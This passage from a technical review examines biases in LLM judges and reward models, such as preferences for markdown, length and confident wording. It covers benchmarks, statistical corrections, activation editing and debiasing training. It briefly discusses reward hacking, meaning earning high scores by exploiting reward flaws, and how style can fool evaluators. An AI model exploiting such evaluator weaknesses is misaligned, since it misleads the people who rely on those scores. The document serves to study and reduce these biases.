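A low score on the hard pairs can also mean that an evaluator cannot recognise the better answer, so researchers also need its accuracy on pairs with matching styles. If it scores 90% on those and 30% on the hard pairs, it can usually recognise the better answer, but style is changing its choice. If it scores 55% and 30%, it does little better than chance even when the styles match.

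Arena-StyleConflict probably exaggerates the bias because it includes only pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer, and some of those votes are mistakes. If the longer answer is really better in 60 of 100 pairs and voters choose the worse answer 20% of the time, they will prefer the shorter answer in 44 pairs, 12 of them by mistake. A perfect evaluator would then agree with only 73% of the selected votes. An evaluator that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. A second set of pairs, in which voters preferred the longer answer, would expose that opposite bias. Voter error alone is still unlikely to explain scores as low as 20% or 23%.

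Neither Arena-StyleConflict nor RM-Bench measures factual accuracy alone. The votes in Arena-StyleConflict record which answer people liked, and the safety part of RM-Bench concerns whether an answer should comply with a request or refuse it.

### The factuality part of RewardBench 2

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a part that directly tests whether evaluators can recognise false answers. It contains 475 questions that people had put to chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also checked that the benchmark's prompts did not overlap with 20 widely used tests.

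Some of the answers are ordinary model output, and others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. In one answer about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, for example, a model invented a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Two language models independently judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers kept an answer only if both models agreed, then spot-checked the results.

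The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of six evaluators chose the right answer, with results on the maths part for comparison. The first two were trained as evaluators, and the other four are general-purpose models used as judges.

| Evaluator | Factuality | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
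| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 85.2 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the best judges now in use. Oddly, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points on factuality. The reward model is unlikely to have more factual knowledge, but it may be better at using its knowledge to choose an answer, or the answers may contain cues that help an evaluator choose without that knowledge.

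Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface cues by having a language model read examples without their labels and propose patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They ran every program on the data and kept the patterns that predicted the label in one half and again in the other, after correcting for the number of patterns tried. This standard is stricter than BiasScope's, but the method can find only patterns that a simple program can detect.

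Three patterns remained in the factuality part. Answers with Markdown section headers were more likely to be labelled accurate. Of these answers, 47% were labelled accurate, compared with 25% of all answers, and the odds of an accurate label were 2.83 times as high with headers as without. Answers with a high share of common short words, or with adjectives such as "renowned" and "famous", were more likely to be labelled inaccurate.

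An evaluator biased toward markdown can therefore gain points on this test without checking any facts. The gain is probably small. Judging from the published figures, only about one answer in 20 has headers, so at most about a fifth of the questions include such an answer. A rule that picked the answer with headers and otherwise guessed would score roughly 29% instead of 25%. That four-point gain is far too small to explain a score of 85%, but it could affect the ranking of two evaluators a few points apart.

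Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the headers, and a pattern in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. When they tested the classifier BERT on other tasks, it relied on nine of ten such patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, but on none of the 13 they could test in film reviews.

The reason the headers predict accuracy is also unclear. Stronger models may use more headers and make fewer mistakes, or a model told to insert errors may format its answers differently. But the labels came from language models, and Soumik found that all five of his judges preferred markdown on factual questions. If the labelling models share that preference, they may have marked some false answers as accurate because of their headers. An evaluator with the same bias would then be scored as correct when it made the same mistakes.

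Requiring two models to agree only partly solves this problem, because strong judges tend to make the same errors, as Hossain and colleagues found. Dropping the answers they disagree on may also remove the hardest cases, where an evaluator's knowledge matters most.

The training results may reflect a similar problem. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models on two preference collections, Tulu and Skywork. Factuality scores were 8 to 13 points higher with Tulu than with Skywork for all five. GPT-4o wrote Tulu's labels, so these reward models may have learned to match the judgments of language models in general, including the ones that labelled the test. But Tulu is also more than three times as large, which could explain the difference without any shared bias.

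Malik and colleagues offer some evidence that RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose answers on other tests. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven such tests. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices, and factuality was the best predictor among the benchmark's six parts. But many of the seven tests cover maths, coding or reasoning. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, which tests factual recall and is the most relevant of the seven to hallucination.

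The average across the benchmark's six parts can also hide a reward model's preference for markdown. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting predicted that an answer was the rejected one. A reward model that favors markdown could therefore score higher on factuality and lower on staying on topic, with little change in its average.

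To find out whether headers influenced the labels, developers could have people fact-check a sample of answers with the formatting removed. To find out whether the evaluator uses headers, they could have it score each answer with and without them. They could also compare the evaluator's accuracy when only the accurate answer has headers with its accuracy when only a false one does.

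## How can biased scores be corrected without retraining?

Developers can correct a biased evaluator without retraining it by changing how they run the judge, by adjusting the statistics they compute from its verdicts, or by editing a reward model's internal activations while it scores an answer. Better prompts made some judges agree more with people but only partly reduced their preference for style. Statistical adjustments can correct the average of biased verdicts, but not the individual verdicts. Editing activations reduced several biases in reward models, but not the preference for agreeing with the user.

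### Prompts and rubrics

The simplest idea is to tell the judge to ignore formatting. Soumik recommends either doing that or converting all answers to one format before judging, but he tested neither. Converting the answers is probably safer because it doesn't depend on the judge following instructions, but it doesn't address bias from length or tone.

He compared several other changes on the same five judges whose preference for markdown he had measured. With the rubric prompt, the judge gives marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, along with a verdict. With the reasoning prompt, the judge analyses the answers step by step before deciding. In a position swap, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and differing verdicts count as a tie. The combined method puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders. The table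 shows the percentage of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which each judge agreed with human labels.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

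The combined method's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5 points) remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning alone remains significant after that correction in only one of Soumik's two statistical tests. No method clearly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, although a sample of 400 would miss real gains of less than about 4 points.

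Some of these gains may have little to do with bias. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini Flash with the plain prompt called only 4% ties. The combined method raised Gemini Flash's share to 16%, which gave it more chances to match a human tie.

LLMBar, the second benchmark, more closely resembles the problem of a well-written false answer. Each pair has one clearly better answer and one with some superficial appeal, so a tie is always wrong. The swap lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama. The combined method lowered Llama's accuracy to 53.5%. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and did not lower any judge's, which makes it the best default of the methods Soumik tested.

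The reasoning prompt also reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro, but both preferences remained strong. The combined method left Claude at +0.73, slightly above where it started, even though Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points. A developer who tracks only agreement with people could therefore wrongly believe that a prompt has fixed a style bias. No method reduced the length bias in every judge, and the reasoning prompt moved GPT-4o from near neutrality (−0.04) to a preference for padded answers (+0.26).

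### Reference answers and claim-by-claim checks

A reference answer gives the judge a fact it may lack, so it helps more with missing knowledge than with bias. Even with a reference, GPT-4o marked down correct answers that expressed uncertainty, and Gemini 3 Pro misjudged student mathematics. Many open-ended questions have no reference answer.

Claim-by-claim checking replaces the single reference with evidence for each statement. A typical procedure has four steps:

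1. Split the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. Find a passage in a trusted source that bears on each claim.
3. Have a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. Reject the answer, or send it for correction, if an important claim lacks support.

In the earlier answer about Canberra, three true claims made a false one harder to notice. Here the evaluator would check the false claim, that Canberra replaced Sydney as the seat of government, by itself against a passage naming Melbourne. The headings, assured tone and other claims would no longer make it seem more credible. Unlike a better rubric, this addresses both style bias and partial validation.

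When an answer passes only if every claim in it passes, small checking errors accumulate. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones, with independent errors. An answer with ten true claims passes only 60% of the time (0.95^10), and an answer with nine true claims and one false one passes 13% of the time. The check stops most flawed answers but also 40% of perfect ones. Accepting an answer when most of its claims have support would let more good answers through, but it would also again let through answers with a false claim among the true ones.

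Checking claims against a source can reject true claims that the source omits and accept false ones if the source is out of date. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove a qualification that made it true. The model that compares claims with passages is itself a learned evaluator, so developers need to measure its sensitivity and specificity as they would for any other judge.

### Panels of different models

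A panel can help only if its members make different mistakes, and strong judges often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the median verdict of three LLM judges with the most accurate single judge on each set of human-marked answers. In the comparisons built around one decision model, Jev, the panel never beat the best single judge, and it trailed by as much as 12.8 points on a collection of essays by English learners. The comparison favours the single judge somewhat, because the researchers picked it using the same answers that they used to score it. But the panel also gave the same wrong verdict as another decision model on 73 of that model's 84 most confident errors.

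These results are evidence against using a panel in place of a better judge. A panel may still be useful for flagging problems, as with Jain's rule of rejecting feedback when four of 14 judges objected.

### A separate bias detector

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, train a second model, the detector, to check the judge's verdicts for bias without retraining the judge. The detector receives the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It outputs its reasoning, then a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If it outputs yes, the judge receives the reasoning and gives a new verdict. The cycle repeats until the detector outputs no or a limit on rounds is reached.

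To train the detector, the researchers collected verdicts on answers with a planted bias. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right without the planted feature but wrong with it. A stronger reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept only the roughly 1,670 explanations that reached the right label. The table shows four judges' percentage accuracy on the biased tests without and with the 8-billion-parameter detector.

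| Judge | Length | Claimed majority opinion | Emotional tone | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6 → 91.2 | 51.8 → 58.8 | 82.4 → 85.2 | 66.5 → 65.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0 → 96.4 | 55.8 → 67.0 | 81.4 → 87.2 | 62.8 → 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2 → 93.4 | 54.2 → 62.2 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 64.2 → 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.2 → 92.0 | 34.6 → 54.0 | 64.4 → 86.6 | 60.7 → 62.4 |

The gains on length are by far the largest, but a detector could score well on that test set by always steering the judge towards the shorter answer. Every pair set a correct number with no working against a long wrong solution to a grade-school maths problem. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a set in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on yes/no labels got none of those pairs right, while the one trained on explanations still performed well.

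Llama's result still looks too good to be explained by removing a bias. With the detector's help it was right on 92% of the biased pairs, but it was right on both the biased and the ordinary version of a question only 44% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the ordinary pairs. Removing a length bias should return a judge to its ordinary accuracy, not raise it 40 points higher. Most likely the detector, itself a reasoning model, solved the maths problem and passed the solution on. That is useful in practice, but it suggests that the method would help less where the detector can't solve the problem either. The tests also did not cover markdown.

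### Recovering the true rate from the pass rate

If the aim is to know how often a model is right, and not to fix each verdict, statistics can help. Solving the earlier equation for a gate's pass rate for the share of true answers gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose it as standard practice for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. For the lenient gate, with a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.25 and a pass rate of 91.8%, the formula gives 0.168 / 0.21, or 80%, which is the true rate in that example. Without the correction, this gate's pass rate would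 overstate the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 95% of the time.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates true answers from false ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate. Dividing by J also magnifies random error, here by a factor of 1/0.21, or about 4.8. With 1,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points for the pass rate and about 8 points for the corrected rate. If the specificity were 0.80, J would be 0.76 and the corrected rate's margin would be about 3 points.

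Those margins assume that the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people have to label a calibration set, and its size adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + g² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

where p is the pass rate on n answers, g is the corrected true rate, s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ true answers, and s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ false ones. With 100 human-checked answers of each kind, the lenient gate's margin grows from 8 to about 19 points. The gate with a specificity of 0.80 has a margin of about 6. No number of extra judge calls can remove the part that comes from the calibration set.

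Lee and colleagues also suggest a small pilot, perhaps ten true answers and ten false ones, to decide which kind to label more of. In this example, the best split of 200 labels is about 129 true and 71 false, but it narrows the margin by less than a point, and a better judge would help far more.

The Rogan–Gladen formula stays valid when the calibration and test sets have different shares of correct answers, provided sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that learns to convert a judge's numerical scores into expected human ratings. The conversion method needed fewer labels for the same precision. But when the share of correct answers in the calibration set was 20 points too high or too low, the conversion method's estimates were off by 14 points, while the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed below 0.7 points.

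These corrections don't make individual verdicts more accurate. The corrected rate shows how many answers are false but not which ones, so the lenient gate still passes the same false answers to users. The formula also can't help with best-of-N selection or training, which require knowing which answer is better.

### When error rates differ between models

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because a judge may find one model's mistakes easier to spot. Suppose models A and B are each right 80% of the time. The judge has the lenient gate's error rates on A, but B writes more persuasively, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.25 on A to 0.15 on B. B's pass rate is then 93.8%, two points above A's. If a developer corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 80% and B gets (0.938 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 89.5%, so the correction widens a spurious lead from two points to 9.5.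 Even if B were right only 78% of the time, the same calculation would put it more than eight points ahead of A.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this amplification by 1/J affects any estimate that uses the same error rates for models whose error rates differ. Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw pass rates.

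He also found such differences in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The table gives J for each combination.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3 answers | Qwen 2.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
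| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, the judges could barely separate Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. One comparison using shared error rates then ranked the weaker model first with high confidence. Being in the same model family as Gemma 3 may explain part of the Gemma judge's poor performance, but it is not the whole cause, because Mistral Large had the same problem.

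Fiedler advises developers to measure J separately for each model and to distrust a shared correction if the values differ. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge, since judges score models weaker than themselves too highly. This advice is sound, but following it requires most of the human labels that reusing one correction would have avoided.

The same problem arises when a developer compares two versions of one system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines the effect of applying the old version's error rates to the new one. If the judge treats both versions alike, the difference in raw scores points in the right direction but is shrunk by a factor of J. If the judge treats them differently, the correction enlarges the resulting discrepancy by dividing it by J. The corrected comparison can also be noisier than the raw one, even when the error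 rates haven't changed. A developer who only needs to know which version is better may therefore be better off with the raw scores, as long as there is evidence that the error rates match.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on the very model under test:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

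Suppose people pass 78% of the labelled answers, while the judge passes 91% of the same answers and 92% of the unlabelled ones. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 78% plus half of the judge's one-point difference, or 78.5%. The method sets λ to reduce noise, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, the version called PPI++ stayed reliable where the shared correction failed, but PPI++ needs labels for each model.

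*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so J was 0.84 and the correction magnified errors only slightly. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs with two human reviewers, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested". In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction moved a comparison between systems in the right direction, but its margin of error was too wide for it to replace direct human ratings of the pairs.

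### Length-controlled win rates

Leaderboards that compare answers in pairs have a different correction. Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval in 2024. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, roughly of the form

log-odds of winning = model's strength + b × length difference + effect of the question

and then calculate how often the model would win if the length difference were zero. Suppose a model wins 65% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62, and the regression attributes 0.40 of that to its longer answers. The remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

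Whether a length penalty appears to help can depend on whether the evaluation adjusts for answer length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences labelled by GRM, a small reward model. One version used GRM's ordinary scores, and the other used scores with a penalty for length. The ordinary version won 47.5% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the penalised version, whose answers were 28% shorter, won 40.2%. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 37.5% for the ordinary version and 44.5% for the penalised version.

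The length-controlled win rate is fairer than the raw win rate if the extra text in longer answers was padding. If that text answered more of the question, the regression removes credit the longer answers had earned. The regression also adjusts only for length, so a model can still gain from headings or an assured tone. Both win rates measure the judge's preferences, so a short false answer that the judge prefers counts as a win under either.

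### Removing a direction from the activations

In a reward model, developers can intervene before the score exists. The model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a final layer turns them into the reward. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a bias, and delete it. For length, they do this as follows:

1. Run the reward model on correct maths solutions in a concise and a padded version, and record the activations in the last layer at the end of each answer.
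2. Average the activations for each version and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the direction p.
3. For each new answer with activations h, compute h′ = h − (p · h)p. The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, so the subtraction removes that part and keeps the rest.
4. Let the final layer compute the reward from h′.

For hedging, the two versions are the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The method needs no retraining and little data.

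The toy score shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, correctness and style, and the reward is 2 × correctness + style. If p points exactly along the style axis, removing it leaves 2 × correctness, and every true answer beats every false one. Now suppose p tilts towards correctness, with coordinates 0.6 and 0.8, because styled answers in the sample were also more often right. Removing p then leaves 0.8 × correctness − 0.6 × style. The weight on correctness has fallen by more than half, and good style now lowers an answer's score.

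On real reward models, the method worked well for simple features. Fein and colleagues report that it narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded maths solutions in all five models. On RewardBench2, it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, which had favoured long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised padding in maths, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers regard this as the expected result of removing an overcorrection. But the model's correlation on RewardBench2 was already positive, so the same length correction can reduce bias on one kind of task and increase it on another.

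Removing the hedging direction made all five models penalize uncertain answers less. For stated confidence, the best correction strength varied by model. Full removal raised the correlation between a model's preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model had already been using confidence sensibly. Removing half of the component did not harm Skywork-Llama-8B. The position correction clearly helped three of the five models.

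Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all of them applied. The researchers' test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, which is a loose standard because the top five models on that leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. They also re-tested the length correction in best-of-N selection.

Fein and colleagues could not use this treatment to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. As with the tilted direction in the toy example, what the reward model uses to favour agreement overlaps with what it uses to identify a good answer. Fein and colleagues argue that the preference for particular models' styles belongs in the same class because it is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

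### Editing neurons or sparse features

Two other methods edit smaller parts of the model. In one, called CIRM, Shinoda and colleagues compute the correlation between each neuron's activation and five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values, so that their activations are the same for every answer.

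The CIRM example, which is close to the subject of hallucination, compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll, and the other, which is longer and uses bold text, invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the invented explanation higher by 0.016, but with CIRM it scored the correct one higher by 0.063.

SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at once, so a feature often has a recognisable meaning. One feature, for example, responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers compare their pairs of markdown and plain answers to find the ten features that markdown activates most strongly and consistently. They then set those features to zero and rebuild the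 activations from the rest. They found most of the formatting features in the model's first few layers.

Both teams tested their methods on RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the better answer has the more elaborate style ("easy"), when the styles match, and when the worse answer has the more elaborate style ("hard"). An evaluator that ignored style would score the same in all three columns. For comparison, Shinoda and colleagues used the length penalty and the length regression, which adjust only the final score.

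| Reward model and correction | Easy | Matched | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
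| Six Llama-based models, uncorrected | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Six Llama-based models, SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

SteerRM closed about 30% of the gap between the easy and hard columns but lowered the score on matched pairs by one point. CIRM hardly changed the gap for GRM and slightly widened it for FsfairX. A model that gets part of its easy score from style should lose some of that score when the bias is removed. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM's stable easy scores as an advantage because other methods lose accuracy there. CIRM seems to have avoided that loss mainly by changing the models little, particularly FsfairX, where it edited fewer than one neuron in a thousand. The comparison with SteerRM is approximate because the reward models differ.

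The regression on length had the largest effect, and it overcorrected FsfairX, which became much better at recognising good answers with less style than good answers with more style. A plain length penalty did better than CIRM on RM-Bench for both models, without access to their neurons.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain activations at each layer, and accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They conclude that debiasing needs sparse features, but their experiment does not test Fein's method. Fein and colleagues remove only the part of an answer's activations that lies along the bias direction, and only in the last layer. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same vector from every answer, plain or formatted, and the change affected later layers too.

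SteerRM needs an autoencoder that fits the reward model, and its features do not transfer safely between models. Applying features found in a Skywork model to a reward model from the Tulu family raised accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%. Features found in the Tulu model itself gave a smaller gain and a much smaller loss.

Shinoda and colleagues also ran a small test of CIRM's effect on truthfulness. They trained two language models on preferences labelled by GRM and FsfairX, with and without the correction, and tested them on TruthfulQA. With the correction, scores were 0.3 to 1.0 points higher in three of the four cases and 0.3 points lower in the other.

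## Does training the bias away make models more truthful?

Developers can retrain an evaluator on pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style, so that style no longer predicts which answer is better. Retrained evaluators do much better on tests of style bias. There is far less evidence that policies trained on their scores become more truthful, and in one experiment, correcting for length made a policy less accurate.

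### Pairs in which style and quality conflict

OffsetBias, a dataset from 2024, is an early example. Its rejected answers are polished but contain serious errors, and developers mix these pairs with ordinary preference pairs. An evaluator that relies on polish gets them wrong, so training pushes it to rely on something else.

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, argue that OffsetBias uses generic errors and doesn't target particular biases. Their own method does so in three steps:

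1. Take an ordinary preference pair.
2. Have GPT-4o write further bad answers to the same prompt. Each looks plausible, contains a subtle mistake and strongly displays one bias, such as confident wording or citations. (For biases of order and context, the method changes the presentation instead.)
3. Have GPT-4o check that the original preferred answer is still the best, and discard the example if it isn't.

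The check removed 11.9% of the examples. A second model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with 83.7% of GPT-4o's decisions, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the check is sound. This is weak support, because a checker that accepted every example would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time.

The reward model then learns from all the answers to a prompt at once. Its loss is

−ln( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(score/τ) over all the answers )

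where s is the preferred answer's score and τ is 0.5. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the ordinary rejected answer scores 1. The loss for these two is 0.13, so there is little left to learn. Adding a stylish false answer that scores 2.5 raises the loss to 1.35, and most of the training signal now goes into lowering that answer's score.

LLM judges are instead trained first to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. They then go through reinforcement learning, which gives one point for each verdict that matches the label and subtracts half a point for output in the wrong format.

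The table compares this targeted training with training on ordinary pairs and on OffsetBias. Clean pairs contain the original answers, and biased pairs add the style to the worse answer. The sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that the style overturns. JudgeBench, which BiasScope also used, is a test with objectively correct labels. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | Training | Clean pairs | Biased pairs | Sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
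|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| | OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 |
| | Targeted | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| | OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 61.4 |
| | Targeted | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
| | OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 60.0 |
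| | Targeted | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 |

Targeted training cut the sensitivity rate by almost half in the judge and by more than half in the two reward models, while OffsetBias lowered it only slightly. However, all three evaluators with targeted training scored 5 to 6.5 points higher on biased pairs than on clean ones. An evaluator that ignored style would do about equally well on both. These three evaluators may have learned to treat polish as a sign of a bad answer, because GPT-4o added the target style only to bad answers in the training data. Part of the gap could come from the test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had confirmed the better answer in most of the biased pairs but not in the clean ones. Testing the evaluators on pairs in which the better answer has the style would show whether they now penalise it, but JudgeBiasBench does not include such pairs.

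The losses on JudgeBench are more worrying for truthfulness. Targeted training lowered accuracy there by 2.6 to 4 points in all three evaluators compared with ordinary training, although scores on the other general benchmarks mostly held steady or rose.

The new loss may be partly to blame. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen reward model on the targeted data with a standard pairwise loss, its sensitivity rate was 14.4%, nearly as low as with the new loss. The model's accuracy on JudgeBench was 63.1%, higher than after ordinary training, and the gap between biased and clean pairs shrank to 1.8 points. This is only one comparison, but it suggests developers can get most of the benefit from the data alone.

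The training and the test also cover the same list of biases, so the results show that an evaluator can learn to resist the styles its developers thought of, but provide little evidence about whether it can resist other styles.

### Finding the biases first

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, look for the biases before training against them. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and propose which behaviours earned one of them the higher reward. Another model adds each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal is confirmed if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls, and further training makes the explainer more likely to produce confirmed proposals. Even after this training, fewer than half of its proposals passed both tests for each reward model.

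The researchers drew up a list of six suspected biases from 50 answer pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B: padding, formal wording, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the user asked, forceful wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They used GPT-4o to write these behaviours into rejected answers, then retrained three reward models on the results. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy in per cent. RewardHackBench tests resistance to reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

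| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data added | Targeted data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
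| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Training on ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the two weaker models. Skywork, which started with the best scores, gained about one point on each test of bias. JudgeBench accuracy rose for one model and fell slightly for the other two.

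The sixth suspected bias shows how hard it is to decide what to train away. In the researchers' example, a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, and the biased answer adds that it is "roughly 80–90%" confident in this estimate. Nothing in the question supports that figure, so a reward model should not reward it. But a reward model trained on many rejected answers that state uncertainty may learn to penalise justified uncertainty too. Most reward models already penalise hedged answers too heavily, and this training could make that worse.

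BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the weights of the reward model's final layer and requires no retraining. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, it makes the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. It then combines the edits for the attributes that seem to influence scores most in a given dataset.

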